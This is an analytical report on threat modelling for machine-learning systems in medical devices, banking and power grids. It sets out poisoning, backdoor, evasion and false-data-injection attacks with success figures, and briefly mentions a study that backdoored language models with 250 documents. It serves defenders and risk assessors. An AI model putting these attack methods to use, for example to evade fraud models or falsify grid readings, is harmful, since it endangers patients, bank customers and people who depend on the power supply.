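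Broader FDA guidance is still in draft. It covers the design, development, deployment and maintenance of devices with at least one AI function, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), and also addresses data and the user interface (Al-Faruque, 2025). Mitra and colleagues report that it lists drift among the risks that cyber threats can affect. Taylor (2026) reports that finishing this guidance is among the FDA's top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026. The agency also plans to draft advice on generative AI, after asking for comments in August on a discussion paper about how to assess and monitor devices that use it (FDA, 2026).

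### Two assessments of one device

Safety engineers who follow ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, consider how likely and how severe each harm would be. They can estimate how often some harms would occur. For example, if a hospital takes 10 urgent head scans a day and its AI model misses 5% of them, the model misses about 180 a year.

The FDA holds that nobody can calculate the likelihood of a cybersecurity incident from past data or modelling, so it tells device makers to assess exploitability instead, meaning how readily someone could exploit a weakness. That claim may not hold for a bank that sees thousands of attempted frauds a year and can measure some likelihoods from its own records, but the maker of a triage model has no comparable record of people altering head scans.

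According to the guidance, a weakness that a hired tester can exploit today will probably become easier for attackers to exploit as the device ages, even if the device itself doesn't change. Before a product goes on sale, its maker can therefore either assume the worst case and add suitable controls, or justify a lower exploitability rating for the device's whole life.

The FDA says the security and safety risk assessments should be kept separate because they use different factors to judge risk and can cover different harms. Two documents from AAMI, a US body that sets standards for medical technology, describe how to connect them. TIR57 sets out principles for managing security risk and the two-way links this work should have with the safety assessment. SW96, a standard with specific requirements, applies the ISO 14971 framework to security over a product's whole life. The maker must also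 show the FDA how it transfers security risks into the safety assessment.

A measure against one type of risk can create another. Suppose each scanner signs its scans and the triage software rejects any scan without a valid signature. This would stop an intruder from altering a scan unnoticed. But if one scanner's certificate expired overnight, the software would reject every urgent scan from it. A better design would send such scans straight to the radiologist with a warning.

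The safety team also has to pass information to the security team. The FDA describes a software fault that a clinician occasionally triggers by accident. The safety team may accept the fault because its effect is rare, but an attacker who learned the trigger could cause it continuously. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers to consider the security implications of known faults.

Separate assessments may still miss causes that combine an accident with an attack. Suppose the signature check fails for a few hours a month during maintenance, and the software then accepts every scan. The safety team sees no harm in this because it assumes the scans are genuine. The security team has listed altered images as a threat, but relies on the signatures to control it. An intruder who waits for the maintenance period could therefore get an altered scan accepted. An attack-fault tree, described earlier,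 would show this combination, but only if somebody from each team helped to draw it.

### From a delayed scan to its causes

An analyst can start on the triage case by estimating the delay in minutes. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 scans are waiting and the radiologist spends 6 minutes on each.

When the model flags an urgent scan, the scan moves to the front of the queue and the radiologist reaches it within 6 minutes. If the model misses it, the scan waits 120 minutes behind the other 20, and longer if the model puts later arrivals ahead of it. Five such arrivals would bring the wait to 150 minutes, 30 minutes longer than at a hospital with no model.

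An urgent scan can also be delayed when the model reads it correctly. If the model has wrongly flagged 10 scans already in the queue, a newly flagged urgent scan goes behind them and waits an hour. An attacker could therefore delay a patient's scan without altering it, by making other patients' scans look urgent.

The analyst then lists attacks and failures side by side.

| What delays the scan | Attack | Failure | Control |
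|---|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't flag it | An intruder alters the image on its way to the model | A new scanner produces images unlike the training data | Sign images at the scanner, and test the model on every new scanner |
| The model flags too many others | An intruder installs a model that flags half of all scans | An update makes the model oversensitive | Raise an alarm when the share of flagged scans changes, and keep the previous model ready |
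| The model never receives it | An intruder drops the image from the network | Staff label a head scan as a neck scan | Show scans without a score in a separate list |
| The queue is unavailable | Ransomware locks the server | A disk fails | Keep a second list in order of arrival |

In each of the last three rows, the same control works against both the attack and the failure because it responds to their common effect. An analyst who started from the harm could think of these controls without knowing any attack. The first row needs separate controls, with image signing to address an intruder and testing to address an unfamiliar scanner. Only an analyst who had considered that someone might alter the images would think of signing them.

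The hospital can add one control that covers both causes in the first row. The radiographer who takes the scan sees the patient and the doctor's request, and could mark the scan urgent by hand. If the model can raise a scan's priority but never lower it, the mark would protect the patient however the model failed.

### Attack trees for a healthcare system

*Threat Modelling for AI/ML-Based Healthcare Systems* (Jaal, 2024), a master's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, applies an attack-based analysis to a hypothetical medical system. A patient wears sensors for blood sugar, heart rate and blood oxygen, which send readings through a phone to a central healthcare system. The central system also holds medical records, supplies data to train a model, and passes the model's predictions to patients and doctors.

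Jaal used Microsoft's threat-modelling tool to draw a diagram with 2 outside parties, 10 processes, 2 data stores, 25 data flows and 6 boundaries. Some earlier diagrams of medical systems showed the whole model as a single outside party. Jaal's diagram shows data preparation, training, tuning and performance monitoring separately, and represents the finished model as a data store that answers queries.

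Jaal applied STRIDE to the parts connected with the model, then used published attack trees to examine three of those parts more closely. Each tree covers one STRIDE threat to one kind of element. The tree for tampering with a data flow, for example, branches into attacks on the channel and attacks on the message. Jaal found that this tree covered poisoning of the training data well. The tree for tampering with a process was much less useful for the data-preparation step, because it covered corrupted software and false credentials but included little on corrupted data. He concluded that an analyst might get good results from STRIDE alone, but not from the trees alone.

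The analysis produced 11 distinct threats. Jaal classed six as specific to AI: poisoning, evasion, model extraction, membership inference, training data reconstruction, and model reprogramming. The other five were conventional: confidentiality breaches, untrustworthy data, model replacement, model theft, and denial of service.

Four experts with backgrounds in security, machine learning or both then answered a 27-question questionnaire. All four considered every threat relevant. Three wanted performance monitoring to begin earlier, during tuning. They also suggested threats that weren't on the list, including human error, rogue employees, physical attacks and backdoors. Jaal left these out as conventional threats that could help someone attack the model.

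He concludes that the study identified all the relevant AI-specific threats, but the questionnaire can't establish this. The experts judged a list he gave them and did not analyse the system themselves, and nobody carried out any attacks. The method is also limited because it excludes human error. A nurse who attaches a sensor to the wrong patient could corrupt the training data as effectively as an intruder, and a safety assessment would have to include such mistakes.

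### Does an attack on a model need a break-in first?

Jaal's abstract claims that AI-specific attacks need some form of conventional attack first, but a later chapter says only that they may need one. If the stronger claim were true, a hospital could protect its model with ordinary security, because stopping the conventional attack would also prevent the AI-specific one.

The claim fits most of the routes in the thesis, where the attacker intercepts training data to poison the model, intercepts a query to evade it, or impersonates the central system to extract it. But the system can also be attacked without a break-in. Jaal allows for training on sensor readings, so any patient can add false data by putting the heart-rate sensor on someone else's wrist.

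Public data is a harder test, but Jaal studied only models that a hospital develops in-house. This excludes most cases where the data or the model comes from elsewhere.

| How false data reaches the model | Break-in needed? |
|---|---|
| An intruder changes labels in the hospital's own training store | Yes, at the hospital |
| An intruder changes a public dataset on the server that hosts it | Yes, but at another organisation |
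| A contributor uploads mislabelled scans to a dataset that accepts submissions | No |
| Someone publishes false medical articles, which a developer collects to train a language model | No |

The strong version is therefore false for the last two rows. In the second row it is true but of little help to the hospital, because the hospital can't secure another organisation's server. Shostack's argument about the altered X-ray also fails when the attacker has permission to supply the data.

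An attacker may not need many false articles. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in language models with only 250 documents, but that backdoor made the models produce gibberish. Teaching a model to recommend the wrong drug might take more documents or fewer. A developer would have to test how many it takes to cause the medical errors that matter.

Jaal cites experiments showing that poisoning and evasion attacks can work on medical data. Jagielski and colleagues showed that poisoning could change patients' drug doses by 139% on average. Mozaffari-Kermani and colleagues poisoned five healthcare datasets in 2015, using several learning algorithms, and Rahman and colleagues carried out evasion attacks on systems for detecting COVID-19. But Jaal doesn't report how much of the data Jagielski and colleagues altered, which an analyst would need to know to judge how feasible the attack was.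 The warfarin experiment described earlier is more useful in this respect because the share of malicious records is known.

A hospital that accepted the strong claim would spend its money on logins and firewalls, which would protect its own training store. But it would also need to find out who can contribute to any outside dataset it uses, check a sample of the labels against the scans, and test the finished model on cases that no outsider supplied.

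### Small groups, local data and reliance

Medical datasets often contain few patients from some groups, and an attack on a small group can take little effort and be hard to notice. Suppose the hospital trains its model on 10,000 scans, of which 40 are of children. Changing the labels on 4 of the children's scans alters 0.04% of the training set but 10% of the scans of children.

The usual tests may not reveal the damage from poisoning. Suppose the test set has urgent scans from 1,000 adults and 20 children, and the model normally misses 2% in both groups. If poisoning raises the rate for children to 30%, the model will miss about 6 of the 20, but the overall miss rate will rise only from 2% to 2.5%, which might look like ordinary variation. Reporting the rate for children separately would show the problem. With only 5 children in the test set, however, there would be a 17% chance that the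 model missed none of their scans, and the hospital would wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

A privacy breach also does more harm when the patient group is small. If a model is trained only on patients with one rare disease, membership inference reveals who has it. An attacker may also infer other facts about a patient. Jaal cites a 2014 study in which Fredrikson and colleagues used a model and some demographic details about a patient to predict the patient's genetic markers.

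Scanners, patients and working habits differ from one hospital to the next, so a model that passed its tests at the maker's site can fail elsewhere without any attack. If each hospital adapts the model to its own scans, an attacker may have to study each version separately. But each hospital then has its own training data to protect, and probably fewer specialists to check it.

Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of working on any one model. If 50 hospitals each run a different version, and the attack succeeds or fails independently at each, it will work at about 5 of them and almost certainly at fewer than 20. If all 50 share one model, the expected number is still 5, but there is a 10% chance that the attack works at every hospital. Patients could then need transfers when the other hospitals have the same problem. The multi-patient harm view should show this risk, because the average is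 the same in both cases.

However, local versions are harder to maintain. The FDA recommends that manufacturers assess each newly found vulnerability for every version still in use, because different versions may carry different risks. A manufacturer with 50 adapted models might have to run the same evasion test 50 times.

How much clinicians rely on the model affects how many of its errors reach patients. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* interprets the FDA's policy on decision support as reflecting a concern about automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking. The FDA considers this bias more likely when clinicians lack time to consider other information, as they often do in an emergency.

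At the imaginary hospital, the model misses about 180 urgent scans a year. If radiographers notice 40% of these and mark them by hand, about 110 patients wait too long. If the radiographers trust the model more after a year of good results and notice only 10%, about 164 patients wait too long, although neither the model nor any attacker has changed. This would also help an attacker, because the radiographers would be less likely to catch an altered scan.

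The radiologist will eventually read every scan in the queue, so a missed flag should cause a delay rather than a missed diagnosis. That protection weakens if the radiologist starts to assume that unflagged scans are probably normal and reads them faster. The hospital can check for this by comparing how long radiologists spend on flagged and unflagged scans, and by having a second radiologist reread a random sample of the unflagged ones.

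## Finance

Banks face fraud attempts every day and count the losses. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) puts worldwide losses from payment card fraud in 2024 at $33.41 billion.

Fraud totals don't show how many thieves shaped their payments to evade a model. Researchers attack fraud and credit models in experiments to find out how much evasion could add to these totals.

### Every test payment is a real fraud

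*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) points out that card thieves can't rehearse their attacks, whereas someone attacking an image classifier can often try thousands of altered pictures before using one. The bank judges every payment as it arrives and may block the card as well as the payment. Thieves have a limited number of cards, so they have to balance learning about the model against using what they already know. Their one advantage is that a payment needn't look normal to a person, because investigators see only the few payments that the system flags.

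Lunghi and colleagues divide the numbers describing a payment into three groups. The thief chooses some, such as the amount, knows others but can't change them, such as the card number, and doesn't know the rest, such as the card's earlier payments. Their attack program takes the known values as input, sets the ones it controls and submits the payment. It receives a reward of 1 if the bank accepts the payment and 0 if not, and uses this to adjust how it sets the values next time.

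They tested the program on simulated card payments against two models, a random forest and a neural network, each backed by a rule that rejected extreme values. The random forest caught 82% of ordinary frauds and the neural network caught 81%. The table shows the share of the program's payments that got through.

| What the thief controls | Model | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
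|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value | Random forest | 15% | 37% | 75% |
| Every value | Neural network | 72% | 86% | 89% |
| Only the payment's own details | Random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| Only the payment's own details | Neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% |

In the last two rows, the thief doesn't know the history of either the customer or the merchant's terminal. Not knowing this limited the attack to 28% against the random forest but didn't protect the neural network at all. A bank that compared the two models only on past frauds would have no reason to prefer either.

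The rates shouldn't go straight into an attack tree, because Lunghi and colleagues balanced frauds and genuine payments in their data, whereas real frauds are rare. But the rise from left to right shows how a thief's profit depends on time. Suppose every accepted payment brings in €250 and every refusal costs the thief a stolen card worth €100. In the first row, 300 attempts bring in 45 × €250 = €11,250 and cost 255 × €100 = €25,500, a loss of €14,250. After 1,000 attempts, the thief is €29,500 ahead. If the bank retrained its model after the first 300 attempts and the new one reacted differently enough, the thief would have to start learning again at a loss.

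Thieves may also plan several payments together. *FRAUDability* (2023) reports that an attack designed to delay detection across a sequence of payments had an injection rate of 92.84%. That was 157% higher than the rate for guessing the amount, which was therefore about 36%.

### Fields that an applicant can't change

Credit models face the same difficulty, because a lender has to let applicants describe themselves. An applicant can overstate their income while using the form normally. But the form supplies only some of the model's inputs. The lender's own system fills in others, such as how much the applicant has borrowed before, and the attacker has to work around them.

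Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, adapted standard attack software to fraud detection at Sony. They used a public set of 1,000 German loan applications and treated the rejected ones as frauds. At first the software failed every time because it used a decision threshold of 0.5, while the model's was 0.192. With the right threshold it always succeeded, but up to 87% of the values it produced were impossible.

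The team then restricted the software to possible values and froze four fields, including age and credit history. It still succeeded every time. In one application, changing only the status of the applicant's current account lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127, which turned a rejection into an acceptance.

Attacks succeeded less often against a fraud detection system in actual use. Cartella and colleagues used a stand-in model to prepare 44 altered frauds, then submitted them to the system. The score fell for 35 of them, and the system automatically accepted 6 (13.6%). That figure is a better guide for an analyst than the 100% success rate, although the researchers had training data that a thief might not get. With only 44 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be between about 6% and 27%.

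Fields can also depend on one another. A loan of €10,000 at 1% interest a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of €10,000 × 0.01 × 1.01³⁶ ÷ (1.01³⁶ − 1), or €332. An attacker who changes the amount but not the instalment creates a record that a simple check would reject.

Zeng and colleagues tested how much such rules matter by attacking two neural networks, one on Lending Club loans and one on online payments. They counted how many attacks changed the decision while keeping the record valid, and averaged the results over three runs.

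| How the attack treats the rules | Loans | Online payments |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them, and the testers discard invalid records afterwards | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Repairs the record after every step | 2,071.0 | 93.7 |
| Repairs the record and changes only fields that an attacker controls | 2,832.3 | 4.3 |

A lender that tested its model in the first way would wrongly conclude that it was almost safe. The last row shows that freezing fields protects a model only if it relies on those fields. The payment model did, but the loan model relied heavily on fields that applicants could change. The counts include every changed decision, even those that turned down a good applicant, so they overstate what a dishonest applicant could gain. The tests also limit how large a change can be, rather than how much it costs the attacker. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*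 (2022) accounts for both what an attack costs and what it earns the attacker.

One defence is adversarial training, which adds altered records to the training data. Zeng and colleagues scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well it ranked risky cases above the rest. The attack in the last row cut the loan model's score from 0.308 to 0.105, and adversarial training raised it to 0.316. Clipping unusual input values made no difference.

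The lender still has to decide which attacks to train on. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) found that training on one attack gave good protection against attacks that use gradients in a similar way, but little against random corruption of the fields. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most balanced protection. A lender should therefore test its defence with attacks it didn't use in training.

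### What model validation leaves out

Banks already have specialists who question models before anyone relies on them. This is part of model risk management, which aims to limit losses from decisions based on wrong or misused models. From 2011, US banks followed a supervisory letter called SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced on 17 April 2026. The OCC, the US Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, announced the same guidance to them in *Model Risk Management* (2026). According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

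The new guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The guidance divides validation into three parts. The last column below adds a question a threat modeller would ask about the imaginary bank's payment model.

| Part of validation | What validators examine | What a threat modeller would add |
|---|---|---|
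| Conceptual soundness | Whether the design, assumptions and choice of data suit the purpose | Which of these data can a customer change? |
| Outcomes analysis | Whether the model's outputs match what happened later | Could a fraud be on record as a legitimate payment? |
| Ongoing monitoring | Whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change | Is someone causing the change? |

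The second question matters most for poisoning. Outcomes analysis would count each of the criminal ring's harmless payments as a correct decision, so the backdoor would slightly improve the model's results until the ring used it.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving", so it doesn't cover the investigators' assistant. Its definition of a model also leaves out simple deterministic rules, so it might not cover the rule that blocks payments at 0.9. The agencies expect banks to use their general risk management for whatever the guidance doesn't cover.

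Two other parts would help a threat modeller. Banks should assess risk across models that rely on the same data, which would lead validators to the device data that both fraud models use in the earlier example. They should also have independent experts challenge each model, and a bank is free to choose a professional attacker of models for this.

### Risk assessment and testing under DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial companies since 17 January 2025. It covers all their information technology, including machine-learning models. Firms must continuously identify sources of risk and review their risk scenarios at least once a year. All but the smallest must also reassess their risks after each major change to their systems or processes.

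A bank could reasonably treat monthly retraining as routine rather than as a major change. It might then assess the payment model in January and not reassess it until it had trained eleven more versions. It could avoid this by deciding in advance which results would call for a new assessment, such as a known evasion that starts to work.

DORA requires yearly tests of the systems that support critical or important functions. Firms that supervisors select must also undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. Testers study the attackers most likely to target the firm, then imitate their methods on its live systems.

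For the imaginary bank, such a test could show whether an intruder can reach the model repository, but it would show less about poisoning. The technical standards require an active phase of at least 12 weeks, whereas the ring waited five months before stealing anything. Poisoning a live model could also harm real customers, so the bank would do better to test that route on a copy.

### ISADM and the Bangladesh Bank theft

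Testers who imitate real attackers need to know which methods those attackers use. Hasan, Shajeeb and colleagues (2025), in *ISADM*, combine STRIDE with ATT&CK and with D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of countermeasures, to produce a ranked list for financial firms. The main steps are as follows:

1. Draw a data-flow diagram and list the STRIDE threats to each element.
2. Search ATT&CK for groups that attack financial firms. Hasan and colleagues found 16.
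3. Score each technique by the number of these groups that use it.
4. Match the techniques to the STRIDE threats, and keep those that reach a chosen score, such as 5.
5. Look up countermeasures for them in D3FEND.

The main case is the 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank. The attackers emailed malware to staff and stole the credentials for SWIFT, the network banks use to send one another payment orders. They then tried to transfer $951 million in 35 orders. Five orders worth $101 million went through before a misspelt word in one order raised suspicion. Malware on the SWIFT server deleted records of the transfers and disabled the printer that would have alerted staff.

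ISADM gave its highest scores to getting someone to run a malicious file (16) and to malicious email attachments (15), both of which the attackers had used. Hasan and colleagues also multiplied each score by an impact rating from 1 to 5. Stolen accounts came third with 6 × 5 = 30, and deleting files to hide evidence came fourth with 5 × 4 = 20. But their full list gives file deletion a score of 8 instead of 5, which would raise its result to 8 × 4 = 32 and move it into third place.

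Hasan and colleagues present the match as evidence that ISADM could have anticipated the theft. The test is partly circular because they attribute the theft to the Lazarus Group, which they mention together with APT38, one of the 16 groups the scores are based on. A fairer test would use only what ATT&CK could have recorded before 2016. They acknowledge that looking back at known cases doesn't reproduce the uncertainty of a live analysis.

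Neither this case nor their second, the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax, involved an attack on a model. The scoring is a problem for learned models because a technique that none of the 16 groups uses scores zero. The list would therefore leave out the ring's backdoor, however much money it could cost the bank. The score also counts groups rather than attacks, so it can't supply the number of attempts needed to calculate yearly losses.

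### The false report of April 2013

On 23 April 2013, attackers took over the Associated Press news agency's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The Dow Jones index of US shares fell by about 1% within minutes, and the S&P 500 briefly lost about $136 billion in value. Prices recovered within minutes, once the agency and the White House denied the report. Some trading programs read news and sell shares automatically, and the speed of the fall suggests they played a large part.

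The agency said that attackers had sent its staff phishing emails before the takeover. An attack tree for the incident might look like this, with the alternatives added for comparison:

- Goal: make trading programs sell on false news (AND)
  - Publish a false report under a trusted name (OR)
    - Take over the agency's Twitter account (AND)
      - Trick an employee into revealing the password
      - Log in and post before anyone notices
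    - Break into the agency's publishing system
    - Deceive a journalist into publishing the report
  - Have the programs read the report and treat it as true
  - Have them sell before anyone publishes a correction

The attackers broke into the agency's account but never breached the trading firms' systems. The report reached the firms from the genuine account through the usual channel, so it would have passed a check on its source. Nobody tampered with a model or its training data, and the programs responded to bad news as designed.

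A trading firm that applied STRIDE only to its own servers could therefore miss the attack. To find it, the firm would have to include the agency in its threat model as an outside party and ask what would happen if the agency's account published a false statement. One control is to wait for a second source before selling, but this delays the sale and fails if the second source is only repeating the first.

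### When many firms share a model or a data vendor

Even a complete attack tree for one firm leaves out how other firms react. Suppose a false report causes a firm's program to sell €100 million of shares. The sale steadily pushes the price down by 0.1%, so the firm sells at an average of 0.05% below the true price and loses €50,000 when it buys the shares back after the price recovers. If ten such firms sell at once, the price falls by 1% and each sells at an average of 0.5% below the true price. Each firm then loses €500,000, ten times as much, although its attack tree is the same in both cases.

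When banks share a fraud model, a thief has more chances to learn how it reacts. Suppose ten banks buy the same model from one vendor, and each limits test payments as the imaginary bank did, so that a thief has a 0.1 chance of learning how the model reacts at each bank. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, a thief who tries all ten banks has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65 chance of doing so. This is higher than the 0.5 chance at a single bank with no limit, although each bank's own attack tree still shows 0.1. The vendor could count test payments across all its customers, which no single bank can do.

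Data vendors can spread harm in the same way. The Equifax attackers copied personal data on about 147 million people. If they had altered credit records instead, lenders across the country could have approved the wrong applicants even if their own systems worked correctly.

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models could take similar positions and worsen a market shock, and that many firms might depend on a few AI suppliers.

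DORA gives supervisors some ways to find such dependence. Firms must assess the risk of relying too much on one technology supplier and keep a register of their contracts, which supervisors can collect and compare. European authorities also directly oversee the suppliers they designate as critical. But a register wouldn't show that dozens of trading programs react to the same free news account, because no firm has a contract for it. To find that out, a supervisor could have firms run one false report through copies of their trading systems on the same day, then add up the orders.

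## Infrastructure

Infrastructure failures can cause harm that can't be undone, such as when people lose their heating in winter. Power, water and transport companies use learned models to forecast demand, predict equipment failures and advise control-room engineers. These models read sensors, and their outputs can start a turbine or close a valve. Engineers call such equipment, and the computers that monitor and control it, operational technology.

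### Safety, old equipment and testing

At a grid operator, physical safety comes first, then keeping the power on, and secrecy usually comes last. This changes which security controls are acceptable. Locking an account after five wrong passwords is sensible at a bank, but it could keep an engineer out of a control system during an emergency. Safety can also conflict with keeping the power on. A relay that disconnects an overheating line protects the people near it but cuts off the customers it supplies.

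Control equipment often stays in service for decades. According to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight US and international partner agencies, many sites rely on older equipment without standardised data formats. The logger cards at the solar farms signed their readings, but older equipment may be unable to. If none of an operator's controllers can sign readings and it replaces 4% of them a year with ones that can, four fifths will still send unsigned readings after five years.

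AI systems are also harder to test in infrastructure. A bank can try a new fraud model on a small share of live payments, but a grid operator cannot responsibly feed a false forecast to a live power grid. CISA advises operators to test a model first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic copies of the system that include real hardware, and only then in service.

### A model that forecasts demand

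An imaginary grid operator uses a model to forecast electricity demand for each hour of the next day. Software uses the forecast to decide which power stations should run, and an engineer approves the schedule. If the forecast is too low, too few stations will be running, and large ones can take hours to start. If it is too high, the operator pays for stations it doesn't need. The analysts rank the losses as follows: injuries and damaged equipment, power cuts, wasted money, and disclosure of data.

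The data-flow diagram shows a weather company, a cloud company that hosts the model, and the power stations as outside parties. The processes are a program that collects meter readings, the training job, the forecasting service and the scheduler. The data stores hold records of past demand and the model file. Trust boundaries separate the operator from each outside party, and the operator's office network from its control network.

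The diagram also includes a flow that the bank's didn't need, which carries measurements of the grid's frequency back to the control room. Frequency falls when demand exceeds supply, so engineers can see a shortage within seconds, even if it wasn't forecast.

The operator keeps 300 MW of generation in reserve. It also compares the weather company's temperatures with readings from its own thermometers, which stops an attacker from using false temperatures to lower the forecast by more than 200 MW. The figures here and in the tree below are invented.

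| Cause | Forecast too low by | Shortage after using the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Drift, because new heat pumps have raised evening demand | 150 MW | None |
| False weather data or meter readings | 200 MW | None |
| Drift and false data together | 350 MW | 50 MW |
| An intruder who changes the forecast directly | 1,000 MW | 700 MW |

The reserve removes drift and false data as separate causes of a power cut, but not the combination. An analyst has to add up the megawatts before drawing the tree, because an AND or OR gate can't do it. The tree covers one winter:

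- Customers lose power because too few stations are running (AND)
  - The forecast is too low by more than the reserve (OR)
    - Drift and false data coincide (AND)
      - The model has drifted by 150 MW (0.3)
      - Someone falsifies weather data or meter readings (0.05)
    - An intruder changes the forecast (0.01)
  - Engineers fail to bring in enough extra generation in time (0.1)

Drift and false data coincide with probability 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. The chance of a shortage from either route is 1 − 0.985 × 0.99 = 0.025. The manual fallback reduces the chance of a power cut to 0.0025. Raising the reserve to 400 MW would remove the combined route and reduce the chance of a power cut to 0.001.

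This assumes that an intruder doesn't affect the fallback. If the same intruder can hide the shortage from the control room, the fallback fails whenever the intrusion succeeds, and the chance of a power cut rises to about 0.011. The larger reserve would then barely help, reducing that chance only to 0.01. A frequency meter that doesn't use the control network would help more, because engineers could still see the shortage.

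If the fallback fails, relays can automatically disconnect some customers so that the rest of the grid keeps running. That limits the harm from a 50 MW shortage to a small share of customers, but the analysts should still count the disconnection as a loss.

### False readings that agree with one another

The tree has a single leaf for false data, but an attacker who alters a meter reading has to get it past the operator's checks. Operators can't measure every part of a grid, so they use state estimation, which combines the available readings with the layout of the network to calculate the rest. The estimator also flags readings that disagree with the others.

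In a false data injection attack on a power grid, an attacker changes meter readings so that they still balance and the state estimator raises no alarm. Suppose one line brings 100 MW into a substation, and two lines carry 60 MW and 40 MW out. If the attacker changes only the 60 to 80, the readings no longer balance and the estimator raises an alarm, but also changing the incoming 100 to 120 restores the balance. In 2009, Liu, Ning and Reiter showed how to construct such attacks for a whole grid.

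In the simplified linear version, the meter readings *z* equal *Hx* + *e*, where *x* is the state of the grid, the matrix *H* describes the grid's layout, and *e* is the small errors in the meters. An attacker picks a false change *c* to the state and adds *Hc* to the readings. The result is *H*(*x* + *c*) + *e*, which is what untampered meters would show if the state had really changed by *c*. The leftover errors are the same as before, so the check passes.

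The attacker needs to know the layout and control every meter that *Hc* changes. At the substation, securing only the incoming meter isn't enough, because the attacker can still report 80 and 20 on the outgoing lines. Securing any two of the three meters prevents any consistent set of false readings.

*Smart False Data Injection attacks against State Estimation in Power Grid* (Mohammad, 2018) describes how an attacker could seek profit rather than a power cut. The attacker could make a line look congested to shift local electricity prices and profit from earlier bids.

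False data injection can affect a learned model, although the attack doesn't require one. If the operator trains its forecasting model on estimated demand, the training data may include false values that have already passed the consistency check.

### Small changes to the weather

An attacker can also mislead a forecasting model without touching a meter. In *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019) changed only the model's temperature inputs. Their attacker doesn't know the model's parameters but can query it. The attacker raises one temperature slightly, then lowers it, and compares the two forecasts to see which way to change it. Repeating this for each input gives an estimate of the gradient.

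A neural network trained to forecast Swiss electricity demand, which usually lies between 6,500 and 9,500 MW, had an average error of 1.58%. Changing its temperature inputs by at most 1°F moved the forecast by more than 500 MW at some hours, and changes of up to 5°F moved it by more than 1,200 MW.

The researchers then used the false forecasts to schedule generation on a small simulated grid with a reserve of 3%. At a demand of 8,000 MW, that reserve would be 240 MW, less than half the size of the larger forecast errors caused by a 1°F change. An attacker who knew the grid's layout and could change the temperature data by 5°F caused power cuts on more than 100 of 122 test days. The grid had over 1.5 times the capacity it needed at peak demand, but too few stations were running.

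The simulation had no engineers who could start more stations as demand rose, so a real operator would probably have fewer power cuts. The experiment supports including false weather data as a leaf in the attack tree, but not the idea that such data would lead to a power cut on most days.

Operators have less room for error after a blackout, when they reconnect customers in stages. In *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025) simulated this process on a local network divided into four parts, each with its own generators. They looked for the smallest number of false weather values that would make the restoration plan fail.

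| Part of the network | False values needed | Demand left without power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The plan did not fail | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 21.6% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 4 | 81.0% |

The size of the forecasting error doesn't explain these differences. In part 4, the generators absorbed a 21 kW error at the first stage, but the plan failed at the second stage, when demand was 2,844 kW instead of the expected 2,822 kW. By then, the generators that balance supply and demand could change their output only gradually. Chao and colleagues suggest having other generators carry more of the load early on, which would keep the balancing generators free to absorb later errors.

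*Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about factories that schedule production around electricity prices. Manipulated price forecasts can erode their savings, and the damage depends on the direction of the errors as well as their size. An analyst should therefore measure an attack by its effect on the schedule, because a small forecasting error may do more harm than a large one.

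Poisoning is possible too. *Mind the Intention* (2026) presents a backdoor attack on the forecasts that guide local distribution networks. As with the bank's payment model, tests on ordinary data might not reveal the backdoor.

### Zones, conduits and a model in the cloud

IEC 62443, a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems, has operators divide a system into zones. A zone is a group of equipment with similar security needs, and a conduit is a controlled channel between zones. The operator gives each zone and conduit a target security level, based on the attacker it should withstand:

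| Level | Protection against |
|---|---|
| 1 | Accidental or casual misuse |
| 2 | Deliberate attacks by simple means, with few resources and general skills |
| 3 | Sophisticated attacks, with moderate resources and knowledge of control systems |
| 4 | Sophisticated attacks, with extensive resources and knowledge of control systems |

The operator compares the target level with the level the zone achieves and adds controls to close the gap. The grid operator might set a target of level 3 for its control network and level 2 for its offices. The levels describe attackers' abilities, not how often they attack, so the operator can't use them as probabilities in the attack tree.

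Many industrial sites arrange their equipment in layers, following the Purdue Model. Sensors and motors are at level 0, local controllers at level 1, control of one process at level 2, control of the whole site at level 3, and business networks at levels 4 and 5. CISA places predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. In this design, an intruder from the internet has to get through the business networks before reaching the control equipment.

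A cloud-hosted forecasting model can break the layered design of a control network. Meter readings travel from the lowest level to a company outside the site, and the resulting forecast influences the power stations. If the cloud company has a permanent connection to the control network, an intruder at that company can bypass the upper layers. The operator can't directly set the security level of the cloud company's computers, so it has to rely on the contract. CISA advises operators to define and check the contract's security clauses.

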